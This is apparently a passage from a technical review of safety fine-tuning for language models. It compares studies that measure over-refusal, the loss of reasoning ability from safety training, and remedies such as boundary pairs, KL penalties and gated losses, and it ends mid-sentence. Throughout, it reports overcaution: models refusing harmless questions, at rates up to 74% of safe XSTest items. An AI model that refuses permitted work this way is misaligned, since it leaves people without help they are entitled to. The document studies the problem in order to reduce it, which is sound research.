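Here ∇z(x) lists how much a small change in each weight would move the log-odds on x. The bracket multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when the same weights control refusal on both prompts. The gate's value on the harmless prompt does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the bracket is 80% as large for a question about killing a mosquito as it is for the harmful prompt paired with itself. A training step that raises the log-odds of refusing the harmful prompt by 1 then raises them by 0.8 for the mosquito question, which takes a refusal probability of 5% to about 10%. If the bracket is only 1% as large for an equation, the change is too small to notice. Switching off the safety loss on the mosquito question can't prevent the rise, because the rise comes from training on the harmful prompt. Preventing it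 requires a loss that counteracts it, such as the task loss or a KL penalty on similar harmless questions, and a training mix full of equations contains few such questions.

### A model that learned to refuse political persuasion

The spread of refusals to harmless prompts can be very large. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted political persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same political topics. They could not take this policy from an existing guard model. Llama Guard 3's elections category, for example, covers only false information about electoral systems.

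They generated the training prompts in stages, from subtopics to specific points to requests in the voices of 38 personas, ranging from moderates to extremists. Qwen3 wrote the refusals itself, under an added instruction to refuse, and WildGuard checked them. One attempt per prompt left 8,009 prompts (19.88%) without an accepted refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 (0.20%), and the team kept 40,401 refusals. After four passes through these refusals and nothing else, the results were:

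| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political prompts refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe responses, average of three general benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Safe XSTest questions refused | 2.00% | 74.00% |

The training prompts were all about politics, yet the model went from refusing 5 of XSTest's 250 safe questions to refusing 185. The fall in unsafe responses probably has the same cause as this rise in refusals, since the general benchmarks also cover subjects far from politics. A model that refuses three-quarters of the safe questions that sound alarming will also refuse nearly all the harmful ones, so the 0.14% unsafe response rate is poor evidence that it can tell the two apart.

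The team's loss routing sends benign prompts to a KL penalty, but this run's data contained no benign prompts, so nothing in training countered the push toward refusal. In other runs, the team added about 5,000 general prompts from SafeChain, an existing safety dataset, and tested two sets of answers to them. With SafeChain's own answers, which came from another model, the trained Qwen3 refused 15.2% of safe XSTest questions. With answers that Qwen3 had written and WildGuard had accepted, it refused 5.2%. In a second version of the refusal data, where the team had filled gaps with stock refusals borrowed from other prompts, switching to Qwen3's own answers cut the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%. Unsafe responses rose modestly.

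A possible reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models at each token of the stored answer. If the model didn't write that answer, the penalty mostly limits changes on wording the model would never have produced. But the second set of answers differs from the first in both its source and WildGuard's check, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The team also wrote 11,955 harmless prompts that look dangerous, with phrases such as "liquidate assets" or "targeted killing" in an academic context. Adding these prompts sharply reduced over-refusal. Their effect on harm is unclear, because the paper's text reports fewer unsafe responses than with refusals alone, but the caption of the matching graph reports more. Unsafe responses were already rare, so they could not have fallen much.

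Broad safety training does not always make models refuse this many harmless prompts. ThinkSafe, which trains on many kinds of harmful prompt, refused 1.2% of safe XSTest questions, according to published results quoted by López-Ávila and colleagues. Its average rate of unsafe responses on the same three benchmarks was 5.6%, well above 0.14% but far below the rate for the model before safety training.

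### Boundary pairs

A boundary pair is two prompts on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer, so a model can't work out which to refuse from the topic alone. In one of the team's pairs, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one tells the model to argue that the force's enforcement of that policy was malicious and deserves condemnation.

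López-Ávila and colleagues used such pairs both for training and for testing. A generator turned each harmful training prompt into a pair, and the team added 4,986 of the harmless halves to the training data, under the KL penalty. For the test they made 1,539 new pairs from an older collection of prompts. The harmless halves had a large effect:

| Held-out pairs | Without boundary data | With boundary data |
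|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.94% (507) | 4.16% (64) |
| Harmful prompts refused | 91.88% (1,414) | 87.72% (1,350) |

The model refused 443 fewer harmless prompts but started answering 64 harmful ones. Whether this trade-off of about seven to one is worthwhile depends on how much harm the answers could do. It probably is when the harmful answer is something like an essay against a border agency.

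Boundary data reduced refusals mainly on prompts like those in the pairs. In a longer run of twelve passes, on data that already included general benign prompts, it cut refusals of the harmless halves from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the XSTest rate was 13.2% both with and without it. On a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, refusals of the harmless halves fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while the XSTest rate rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. The formula for a single step would suggest this pattern, because pairs about politics hold refusal down on prompts with similar gradients, and the gradient for a question about killing a Python process is apparently not very similar.

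The test is also easier than it looks because the same kind of generator produced the training and test pairs, and the team did not finish checking them for near-duplicates. One harmless test prompt is about a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened, so even a good answer would have to begin by objecting to the premise. Which prompts count as harmful depends on the chosen policy, as the team acknowledges, and many developers would want a model to write the essay about the border agency.

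These results all concern one topic, and most come from one model and one random seed, the number that sets the order of the training data and other random choices. When the team repeated three of the training recipes with a second seed, XSTest rates differed by up to 8 percentage points at the same stage of training. The fall from 15.2% to 5.2% is only slightly larger than that, but the matching fall from 25.2% to 4.4% makes it more credible. The rise to 74% and the drop in refusals of harmless halves are far too large to come from a change of seed. The loss of 4.2 points on the harmful halves is less certain, because the seeds differed by up to 3.1 points on that measure.

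### Harmless words in harmful prompts

Shared weights explain how a refusal can spread to harmless prompts, but not which features of a prompt cause it. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to associate refusing with the harmless parts of harmful prompts, which they call refusal triggers. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and training the model to refuse the request also teaches it to associate those phrases with refusing.

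To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else. A request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open a cabinet and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote these harmless requests at three increasing distances from the original. The table gives the percentage refused by a version of Llama 3 whose safety training others had undone, before and after new training on refusals:

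| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | 20% of the weight on refusals, 80% on benign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, wording kept | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Reworded | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| May drop one detail | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| May drop several details | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The model refuses less often as the wording moves away from the training prompts, which fits the theory that specific phrases trigger refusals. But it still refused 45% of the most distant requests, so those phrases can't explain every refusal. Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states in Llama 2 and found that the everyday questions it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This is a correlation, so the refused questions could resemble the triggers for some other reason.

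Their remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers. With 248 triggers as the benign data, the Llama 3 model refused 21% of Koala, a set of everyday questions, compared with 57% when the benign data was about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the refusal rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. However, the model also complied with more harmful requests, and the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. On all five harmless test sets, the model still refused more than it had before safety training.

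The comparison with Alpaca probably overstates the method's benefit. The Alpaca-trained model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, a far worse result than other teams report for similar mixtures. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, three models trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals still answered 66% to 79% of the safe XSTest questions. A comparison within Xue and colleagues' method is more persuasive. When they replaced the triggers with more distant rewrites, the refusal rate on Koala rose from 21% to 55% and then to 60%. The harmless examples, like the boundary pairs, worked best when they were close to the harmful ones.

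### Measuring the overlap directly

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured the overlap between prompts' gradients by approximating a whole-vocabulary version of the bracket in the formula above, using 25 toxic prompts, 25 seemingly toxic ones and 25 ordinary ones. The overlap between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high and barely changed during ordinary safety training, so the training did little to separate them. In a small Qwen model, even the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% early in training, before the model had generated a refusal to any prompt of that kind.

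They then tried to reduce the overlap before safety training began. In this extra stage, called contrastive refinement, a loss on one of the model's middle layers pushes the hidden states of toxic and seemingly toxic prompts apart. The layers after it stay frozen. The later safety training is the same with or without the extra stage. A control group of models got the same seemingly toxic prompts as ordinary training examples instead. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts answered was:

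| Model | Safety training only | With the prompts as ordinary examples | With contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 59% | 59% | 85% |

The share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 72% to 81% on the smallest model and fell by one or two points on the others. Of the explanations discussed here, this one comes closest to having a causal test, because the team changed the overlap and over-refusal changed with it. But the method trained on XSTest's safe questions, so its XSTest scores of 93% to 98% are weak evidence. The team also took the seemingly toxic prompts for its overlap measurement from XSTest, so the overlap may fall less on prompts that weren't used in the contrastive stage.

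### The sentence that begins a refusal

To test whether stock openings cause over-refusal, Kim and Kim, in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains the danger. They trained base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts, and changed only the form of the responses to the harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the share of safe XSTest questions answered was:

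| Response to harmful prompts in training | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% |
| Statement only | 48% |
| Rationale only | 71% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% |
| One of 15 differently worded statements, then rationale | 55% |

The "thank you" opening did almost as much damage as an apology, even though it doesn't express a refusal. This suggests that the problem comes from using a fixed opening only in responses to harmful prompts. The model can learn to produce that opening whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, and the rest of the response then follows from it.

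A further experiment added the statement only to responses whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the other statement-trained models stayed at 88% or above. The evidence for "money" is weaker. The share of "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was chosen. With 50 questions per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

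Removing the statement made the models slightly less safe. The Llama model still complied with 2% of the requests in one harmful set, but its compliance rose from 2% to 6% in another. On Mistral the two rates rose from 1% to 4% and from 0% to 6%, so some of its gain in helpfulness may have come from becoming less safe. The versions with and without the statement handled disguised harmful requests about equally well.

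### Over-refusal without any refusals

*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* disputes the common belief that safe answers to toxic instructions cause over-refusal. Its training data contained 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts with harmful responses, and no refusals. On the harmful responses, the team applied a loss that pushes the model's next-token predictions away from what the response contains:

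L_safety = − average over responses of Σ_t ‖ e(y_t) − Σ_w q_t(w) · e(w) ‖²

The vector e(w), scaled to length 1, represents the meaning of token w. The next token in the harmful response is y_t, and q_t(w) is the model's probability for w at that point. Minimising the loss moves the average predicted meaning away from the harmful token. The loss is a substitute for the earth mover's distance that takes less compute. That distance is the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability between tokens, where moves between unrelated meanings take more effort. Because the loss applies only to toxic prompts, the objective has a hard gate.

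Over-refusal still rose as safety improved. The team plotted over-refusal against safety at many stages of training and compared the results with those from training on safe answers to the same toxic prompts. The points from both methods fell along the same curve, so the team concludes that refusals in the training data do not cause over-refusal.

The experiment shows that over-refusal can arise without fixed refusal openings. It is weaker evidence that the wording of refusals makes no difference, because Kim and Kim changed only the wording and saw a large effect, including on Llama 3.1 and Mistral models of the same sizes as those in this experiment. The two findings are easier to reconcile near the top of the safety scale, where methods whose safety scores differ by a few prompts can differ widely in over-refusal. Whichever loss is used, refusal training changes weights that the model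 also uses for harmless prompts, so refusal spreads to them, and a fixed opening probably makes it spread further.

Studies conflict more sharply over remedies. The same team generated 3,335 seemingly toxic prompts from the toxic words in their data, had another model answer them, and added them to the training set. Llama 7B became less safe than without them. When the team raised the safety weight to compensate, the model sometimes stopped answering in English. Yet contrasting examples of this kind helped in the studies by López-Ávila and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues. One difference is that this team used another model's answers under a supervised loss, while López-Ávila and colleagues used the model's own answers under a KL penalty. Another is that this team's safety loss rewards distance from harmful text without giving the model any particular text to write instead, so raising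 its weight could easily damage the language. Nobody has tested which difference matters.

### How many refusals make a difference

Many of these comparisons depend on XSTest's 250 safe questions. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the count. For an observed rate p on n prompts, the 95% Wilson interval, which behaves well at low rates, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

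Applied to the rates in the political-persuasion study, it gives:

| Refusals out of 250 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.9% to 4.6% |
| 13 | 5.2% | 3.1% to 8.7% |
| 38 | 15.2% | 11.3% to 20.2% |
| 185 | 74.0% | 68.2% to 79.0% |

On 250 prompts, a model with 5 refusals and one with 10 (4%, with an interval of 2.2% to 7.2%) could easily have the same underlying refusal rate. Comparing them prompt by prompt is more sensitive, because both models answered the same prompts. But even if the second model refused every prompt the first did and five more, a difference that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time between models with the same underlying rate. Two models with zero refusals are also hard to rank, since zero out of 250 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

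The interval accounts only for variation in which prompts are in the test, not for differences between random seeds. It is also calculated as if the questions were independent, although many of XSTest's questions resemble one another. With 1,539 boundary pairs, the interval around 4.16% is narrower, from 3.3% to 5.3%, but a larger test built by one generator can still be consistently biased.

### When the judge also chose the training data

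Studies also count refusals differently, so the same refusal rate can describe quite different models. Xue and colleagues search for stock phrases, which would miss many refusals by a model trained on rationales alone. *Refuse without Refusal* therefore uses a large language model as the judge and counts partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures to comply. The judge's verdicts agreed well with those of human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

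Over-refusal can go undetected when the same guard model filters the training data and judges the result, as WildGuard does in the work of López-Ávila and colleagues. Suppose WildGuard misclassifies a polite evasion, such as a suggestion to consult official sources, as an answer. Evasions then pass the filter into the benign training data, the model learns to evade, and WildGuard counts the evasions as answers in the test. Measured over-refusal falls, but users get no more help than before. Testing on more prompts would not reveal the error, because WildGuard would repeat it.

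This could affect the fall from 15.2% to 5.2%, since WildGuard had checked only the second set of benign answers. It is less likely to explain the boundary result, because the team added those 4,986 answers without checking them with WildGuard, and a rebuilt set that WildGuard had checked did no better. The evaluation has another small bias in the model's favour, because it counts any WildGuard output without a readable verdict as a non-refusal.

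A second judge, Llama Guard 3, rated whether responses on the harmful benchmarks were unsafe. In runs with enough variation to compare, the unsafe rate fell almost exactly as WildGuard's refusal rate rose, with correlations of about −0.99. This supports WildGuard's refusal ratings on harmful prompts, but an independent check of its ratings on harmless prompts would need a second refusal judge or people to read a sample of the responses.

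### Refusals in current models

The newest commercial models seem to refuse harmless requests much less often than the research models above. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" in the company's standard tests. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, refused 0.04% of harmless requests with rich context, according to thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. A test with 250 questions could not distinguish that rate from zero. The rate is also not comparable with an XSTest score, because context that explains a request makes it easier to recognise as harmless.

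Separate classifiers that run alongside a model also block some requests, whatever the model itself would have answered. In June, thezvi estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that about 5% of a user's ordinary queries triggered Fable 5's safeguards. A blocked biology question, for instance, went to the older Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that by July that model's classifiers were triggering 85% less often than Fable 5's, which would be under 1% of queries if the earlier estimate is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but more frequent blocks than Opus 5. A low refusal rate for the model alone can therefore understate how often people fail to get the answer they wanted.

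Opus 5.5 still shows a trade-off between helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without its production safeguards, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests the least often.

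## Does a gate protect ability on harmless tasks?

Safety training can make a model worse at answering harmless questions, even if it refuses none of them. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models safer, calls such a loss of reasoning ability a "safety tax".

Over-refusal can account for part of a lower score, because a refused problem earns no marks:

accuracy = (1 − refusal rate) · accuracy on the problems the model answers

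A model's score on harmless problems can fall because it refuses some of them or because it makes more mistakes, and ending refusals recovers only the first kind of loss. For example, a model that solved 80% of problems would score 76% if it began refusing 5% of them and still solved 80% of the rest, and ending the refusals would bring it back to 80%. In *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model's mathematics score first improved, but refusals affected it late in training, when the model began to refuse some harmless questions.

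The tests cover several kinds of ability. The mathematics tests range from school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME). HumanEval tests coding by running the programs the model writes. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four choices, and BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks. AlpacaEval measures instruction-following and answer quality by having a judge model compare each answer with a reference answer. Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, so one version of AlpacaEval corrects for length.

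These scores can move in opposite directions. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on safe responses, its accuracy on MATH-500 (500 harder problems) fell from 77.6% to 31.8%, but its BBH score rose from 44.5% to 48.1%. Training the 3-billion-parameter version on pairs of better and worse responses left its MATH-500 accuracy almost unchanged (66.3% to 67.0%) but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 50% to 35.1%. Testing only BBH in the first experiment, or only mathematics in the second, would have missed these drops.

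### The safety tax on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in reasoning models. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already had reasoning training. They fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 harmful prompts, using one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every prompt with the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other is a sample from SafeChain, with long reasoning that a DeepSeek model wrote. The results, in percent, were:

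| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had raised the average by 22.6 points, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9. AIME has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there amounts to three problems. DirectRefusal's loss on MATH-500 amounts to 214 of 500 problems, which is far too many to be due to chance.

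DirectRefusal also lowered the GPQA scores of two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models by about 15 points each. The SafeChain sample lowered the score of one of them, a DeepSeek model, by only 1.0 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that this training text did less damage because a related model had written it. The other model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points with SafeChain, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so a loss of reasoning ability does not always come with a gain in safety.

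A gate would have changed nothing in these runs, because every training prompt was harmful and g(x) would always have been 1. The model lost much of its mathematical ability even though the safety loss was never applied to a mathematics problem. SafeChain had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues used only the harmful prompts from that data, and the lack of benign prompts may explain part of the disagreement.

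Later results show smaller losses. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for DirectRefusal and SafeChain on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks changed by between −4.7 and +2.6 points. (The DirectRefusal figures for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 match those of Lee and colleagues, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.) But the training also improved safety less. On the smallest model, DirectRefusal lowered harmful responses on HarmBench only from 38.2% to 33.1%. Its largest reduction, from 52.3% to 32.4%, was on the model that lost 4.7 points of reasoning accuracy.

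*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to keep the weights most important for reasoning frozen during safety training. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off. DirectRefusal, however, had the shortest reasoning and the largest loss. If both results hold, using one fixed text for every prompt may do more harm than brevity does.

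### One KL penalty for every prompt

A uniform KL penalty is the usual protection against such losses, and Shen and colleagues measured its drawbacks. Their method, SIRL, uses the model's confidence as the reward, because they had found that safety-trained models are more confident when refusing harmful requests than when complying. The reward for a response is minus its average entropy, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. SIRL needs no labels and applies the same reward and KL penalty to every prompt.

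Shen and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, β, and measured the average share of attacks the model withstood across 20 kinds of jailbreak. The scores match those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which withstood 84.3% before training. A weak penalty (β = 0.0001) raised this to 99.7%, but the model lost 5.6 points on BBH and 3.7 on HumanEval. A strong penalty (0.01) raised it only to 93.6%. A middle value (0.005) gave 98.3% and the best ability scores, 71.6% on BBH and 61.3% on HumanEval, up from 70.9% and 59.1% before training.

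The loss on HumanEval is six of its 164 problems, so the BBH result is the stronger evidence of damage.

The full sweep makes a weaker case for a gate than its two extremes do, because at an intermediate penalty, β = 0.001, the model withstood 99.1% of attacks and kept its abilities. A gate that removed the penalty only from harmful prompts might have raised that rate by 0.6 points, to the 99.7% reached with the weakest penalty. Shen and colleagues found good results across a tenfold range of β, from 0.0005 to 0.005, so the fixed penalty did not need fine adjustment here. A gate might matter more where no single value works this well, but they did not test a gate.

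### A stronger penalty on benign prompts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues do use a gate. Their method, Beacon, trains with GRPO on labelled harmful and benign prompts. A reward model scores each response for safety (r_s), utility (r_u) and honesty (r_o), and the reward is

R = F · r_s on harmful prompts, and R = F · min(r_s, (r_s + r_u + r_o) / 3) on benign ones

F is a format score of 0 or 1, as in TARS. The reward on benign prompts is thus the smaller of the safety score and the average of all three scores. Here is how it would treat three answers to the question about killing a Python process, with invented scores:

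| Answer | Safety | Utility | Honesty | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives the correct command | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adds a way to crash a colleague's computer | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The average keeps the refusal from winning on safety alone, and the minimum keeps the third answer's usefulness from making up for its danger. The safety score r_s sets the reward whenever it is lower than the average of r_u and r_o. The minimum therefore gives some protection when a risky prompt isn't flagged, because a harmful answer still can't receive a reward above its safety score. A harmless prompt flagged by mistake has no such protection, because the safety score alone then sets the reward, as on Llama 2's tagged prompts.

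Beacon's second device is a KL penalty that applies only to benign prompts:

J_benign = J_GRPO − λ_b · KL(π_θ ‖ π_base)

J is an objective to maximise, and π_base is the model before safety training. The name "benign-only" is slightly misleading, because J_GRPO already includes a KL penalty on every prompt. That penalty and the benign-only penalty each have a weight of 1, so if they use the same reference model, the total KL weight is 1 on harmful prompts and 2 on benign prompts.

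Beacon includes a risk-gated safety loss, a supervised loss on a safe reference answer that it adds only on harmful prompts. This loss helps when all eight responses in a group are equally unsafe, because GRPO then has no differences between responses to learn from. Beacon also discards the 25% of response pairs with the smallest difference in advantage.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed these parts in turn on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. All figures are percentages, and the starting model and plain GRPO come from their main comparison:

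| Version | Safety error | Safe XSTest questions refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.57 | 0.4 | 76.08 |
| Plain GRPO | 15.52 | 2.0 | 78.07 |
| Full Beacon | 1.88 | 1.2 | 80.64 |
| Without the benign-only KL penalty | 2.25 | 6.6 | 79.94 |
| Without the split reward | 2.04 | 7.8 | 79.96 |
| Without either | 2.36 | 14.4 | 78.89 |

Both devices clearly reduced over-refusal, but their effect on ability was much smaller. Removing the KL penalty lowered the average score on four benchmarks by 0.70 points, and removing the split reward lowered it by 0.68. If the model went from never solving a single AIME problem to always solving it, that average would rise by 0.83 points. With only one figure for each version, either difference could be chance. The 1.75-point drop from removing both is more convincing.

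The safety column needs some caution because safety error must be defined differently in at least some rows of the ablation than in the main comparison. In the main comparison, it is the average of four rates, three of harmful responses and one of refusals on XSTest. A refusal rate of 14.4% would add 3.6 points to that average by itself, more than the total of 2.36 in the last row.

A more basic problem is that Qwen3 showed no loss of reasoning ability to prevent. Every version in the ablation, even the one with neither device, scored higher on reasoning than the starting model. Part of that gain may not reflect better reasoning. Training on DirectRefusal, which contains only refusals, raised the same model's GPQA score from 50.7% to 59.4%. Refusals are unlikely to teach graduate-level science, so the increase more likely came from a change in the format or length of the answers.

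An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would have been a better subject for the ablation. Plain GRPO lowered its reasoning accuracy from 67.7% to 63.3% and raised its refusals of safe questions from 0.4% to 25.6%. With full Beacon, accuracy was 67.9% and refusals were 0.4%. This is the best result here for protecting ability, but without an ablation on that model, we can't tell which part of Beacon was responsible.

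### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of ability that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. Goel and colleagues instead call the trade-off an artefact of training objectives that do not adapt to risk. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) claim to characterise fundamental limits in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*.

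Chen, Shen and colleagues study a model that learns a new task while a second loss, with weight λ, keeps it close to safe answers on a set of safety data. They assume that log-probabilities are bounded and that the model is flexible enough to produce the ideal answers for both datasets. Let G be the gap between the trained model's loss on the task and the lowest possible loss. They prove that

G ≤ λ · Σ D(x) · KL(safe answers to x ‖ task answers to x)

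The sum runs over prompts that occur in both datasets, and D(x) is prompt x's share of the safety data. Suppose 2% of the safety data consists of shared prompts, the divergence on each is 3, and λ is 0.5. Then G is at most 0.5 · 0.02 · 3 = 0.03. If the datasets share no prompts, G is zero.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the loss of ability, so it doesn't prove that any loss must occur. A companion theorem gives an upper bound on the loss of safety, and part of that bound falls as λ rises. The trade-off in the theory arises because the two bounds move in opposite directions. Chen, Shen and colleagues also analyse a limit on how far the weights may move, and their result for ability is again an upper bound on the loss.

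This theory is favourable to a gate. Loss routing with correct labels gives each prompt either the safety loss or the task loss, so no prompt has two conflicting targets and the ceiling is zero. But the proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task's answers on task prompts and safe answers on all others, and it assumes that one set of weights can do both. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may not find such weights, since training on harmful prompts alone damaged the model's mathematical ability.

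The experiments also leave the question open. Chen, Shen and colleagues used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and took their "safety" data from Orca, a general set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. Fine-tuning on code, which overlaps little with Orca, left a smaller gap in ability than fine-tuning on Alpaca, which resembles Orca. This supports the prediction about overlap, but it doesn't measure how learning to refuse affects ability.

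Goel and colleagues' theorem shows only that, under idealised assumptions, adaptive weights do at least as well as constant ones. The best adaptive weights may still reduce ability somewhat, so the two theories don't contradict each other. Neither theory accounts for prompts interfering with each other through the model's shared weights, which is the most likely source of a trade-off that no gate could remove.

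Their measurements are less favourable than their claim. They fine-tuned five models on GSM8K's training problems and tested them on its test problems. The comparison includes Constrained SFT, which limits changes to the first few tokens of every response, whatever the prompt. The percentages correct were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained SFT | Gated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
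| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.7 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.4 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 72.6 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.7 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 70.2 |

The gated method beat ordinary fine-tuning on every model, by 3.6 points on average. It matched Constrained SFT, with an average difference of 0.03 points. Four of the five models were best at mathematics before any fine-tuning. A penalty that kept those models closer to where they started would presumably have helped, so this test can't show the harm that a strong uniform penalty does to learning.

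On Alpaca, with 1% to 9% harmful examples mixed in, the gated method won fewer comparisons than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 25 settings, by about 2 percentage points on average. It was about 1 point ahead of Constrained SFT, and nearly half of that lead came from one setting. The 2-point loss is modest compared with the large gain in safety that Goel and colleagues report on the same mixtures.

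Safety and ability may trade off in some models but not others. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a version of the common fine-tuning method LoRA that aims to preserve safety. SafeLoRA improved safety on two Llama models but consistently lowered their ability. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on science questions, both safety and accuracy got worse.

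### Separating the gate from the benign data

A gate that opens only on harmful prompts makes a difference only if the training set also contains benign prompts, and those prompts may protect ability by themselves. On the DeepSeek model that lost ability under plain GRPO, DirectRefusal lowered average reasoning accuracy by 4.7 points. ThinkSafe, which adds benign prompts but no gate, lowered it by 0.1 points, and Beacon, with its gate and all its other parts, raised it by 0.3 points. Most of the protection was therefore possible without a gate, although ThinkSafe also trains on the model's own answers, which may have helped as much as the benign prompts.

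A study has to keep the data fixed to isolate the gate's effect. The ablation by Chen, Zhang and colleagues apparently does, so added benign data can't explain the 0.70-point gain from the benign-only penalty. But removing that penalty also weakens the total penalty, and they did not try a weight of 2 on every prompt. The gain could therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than from limiting the penalty to benign prompts.

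Goel and colleagues also compare methods on the same data, but Constrained SFT differs from their gated method in more than the gate. It constrains early tokens more than later ones, and in the main experiments it updates all of the model's weights, whereas the gated method uses LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Their sweep over fixed KL weights is closer to the right control, but for it they report only attack success on harmful data, not ability scores. Kim and colleagues compare a split reward with a single one, with fewer other differences between the conditions, but they measure safety and refusals rather than ability. None of these experiments compares how a gated and an ungated penalty of the same strength, on the same data, affect harmless tasks.

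## What are the alternatives to switching the loss on by prompt?

Even if every prompt is labeled correctly, switching the loss on by prompt has two problems. The label doesn't determine how much of a question about lock-picking, for example, the model should answer. Training the model to refuse flagged prompts also makes it refuse some unflagged ones, because the same weights handle both. Developers have tried to avoid these problems by scoring the response, training the model to check every prompt for danger, limiting the damage a training step can do, or switching safety measures on at run time without changing the weights.

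### Scoring the response

OpenAI trained its o3 model to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of the prompt. The model gave full electrical details for igniting a firework compound when a user asked in neutral technical terms, but refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues from this case that a yes-or-no decision on the prompt works poorly for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends.

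Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores what the model writes:

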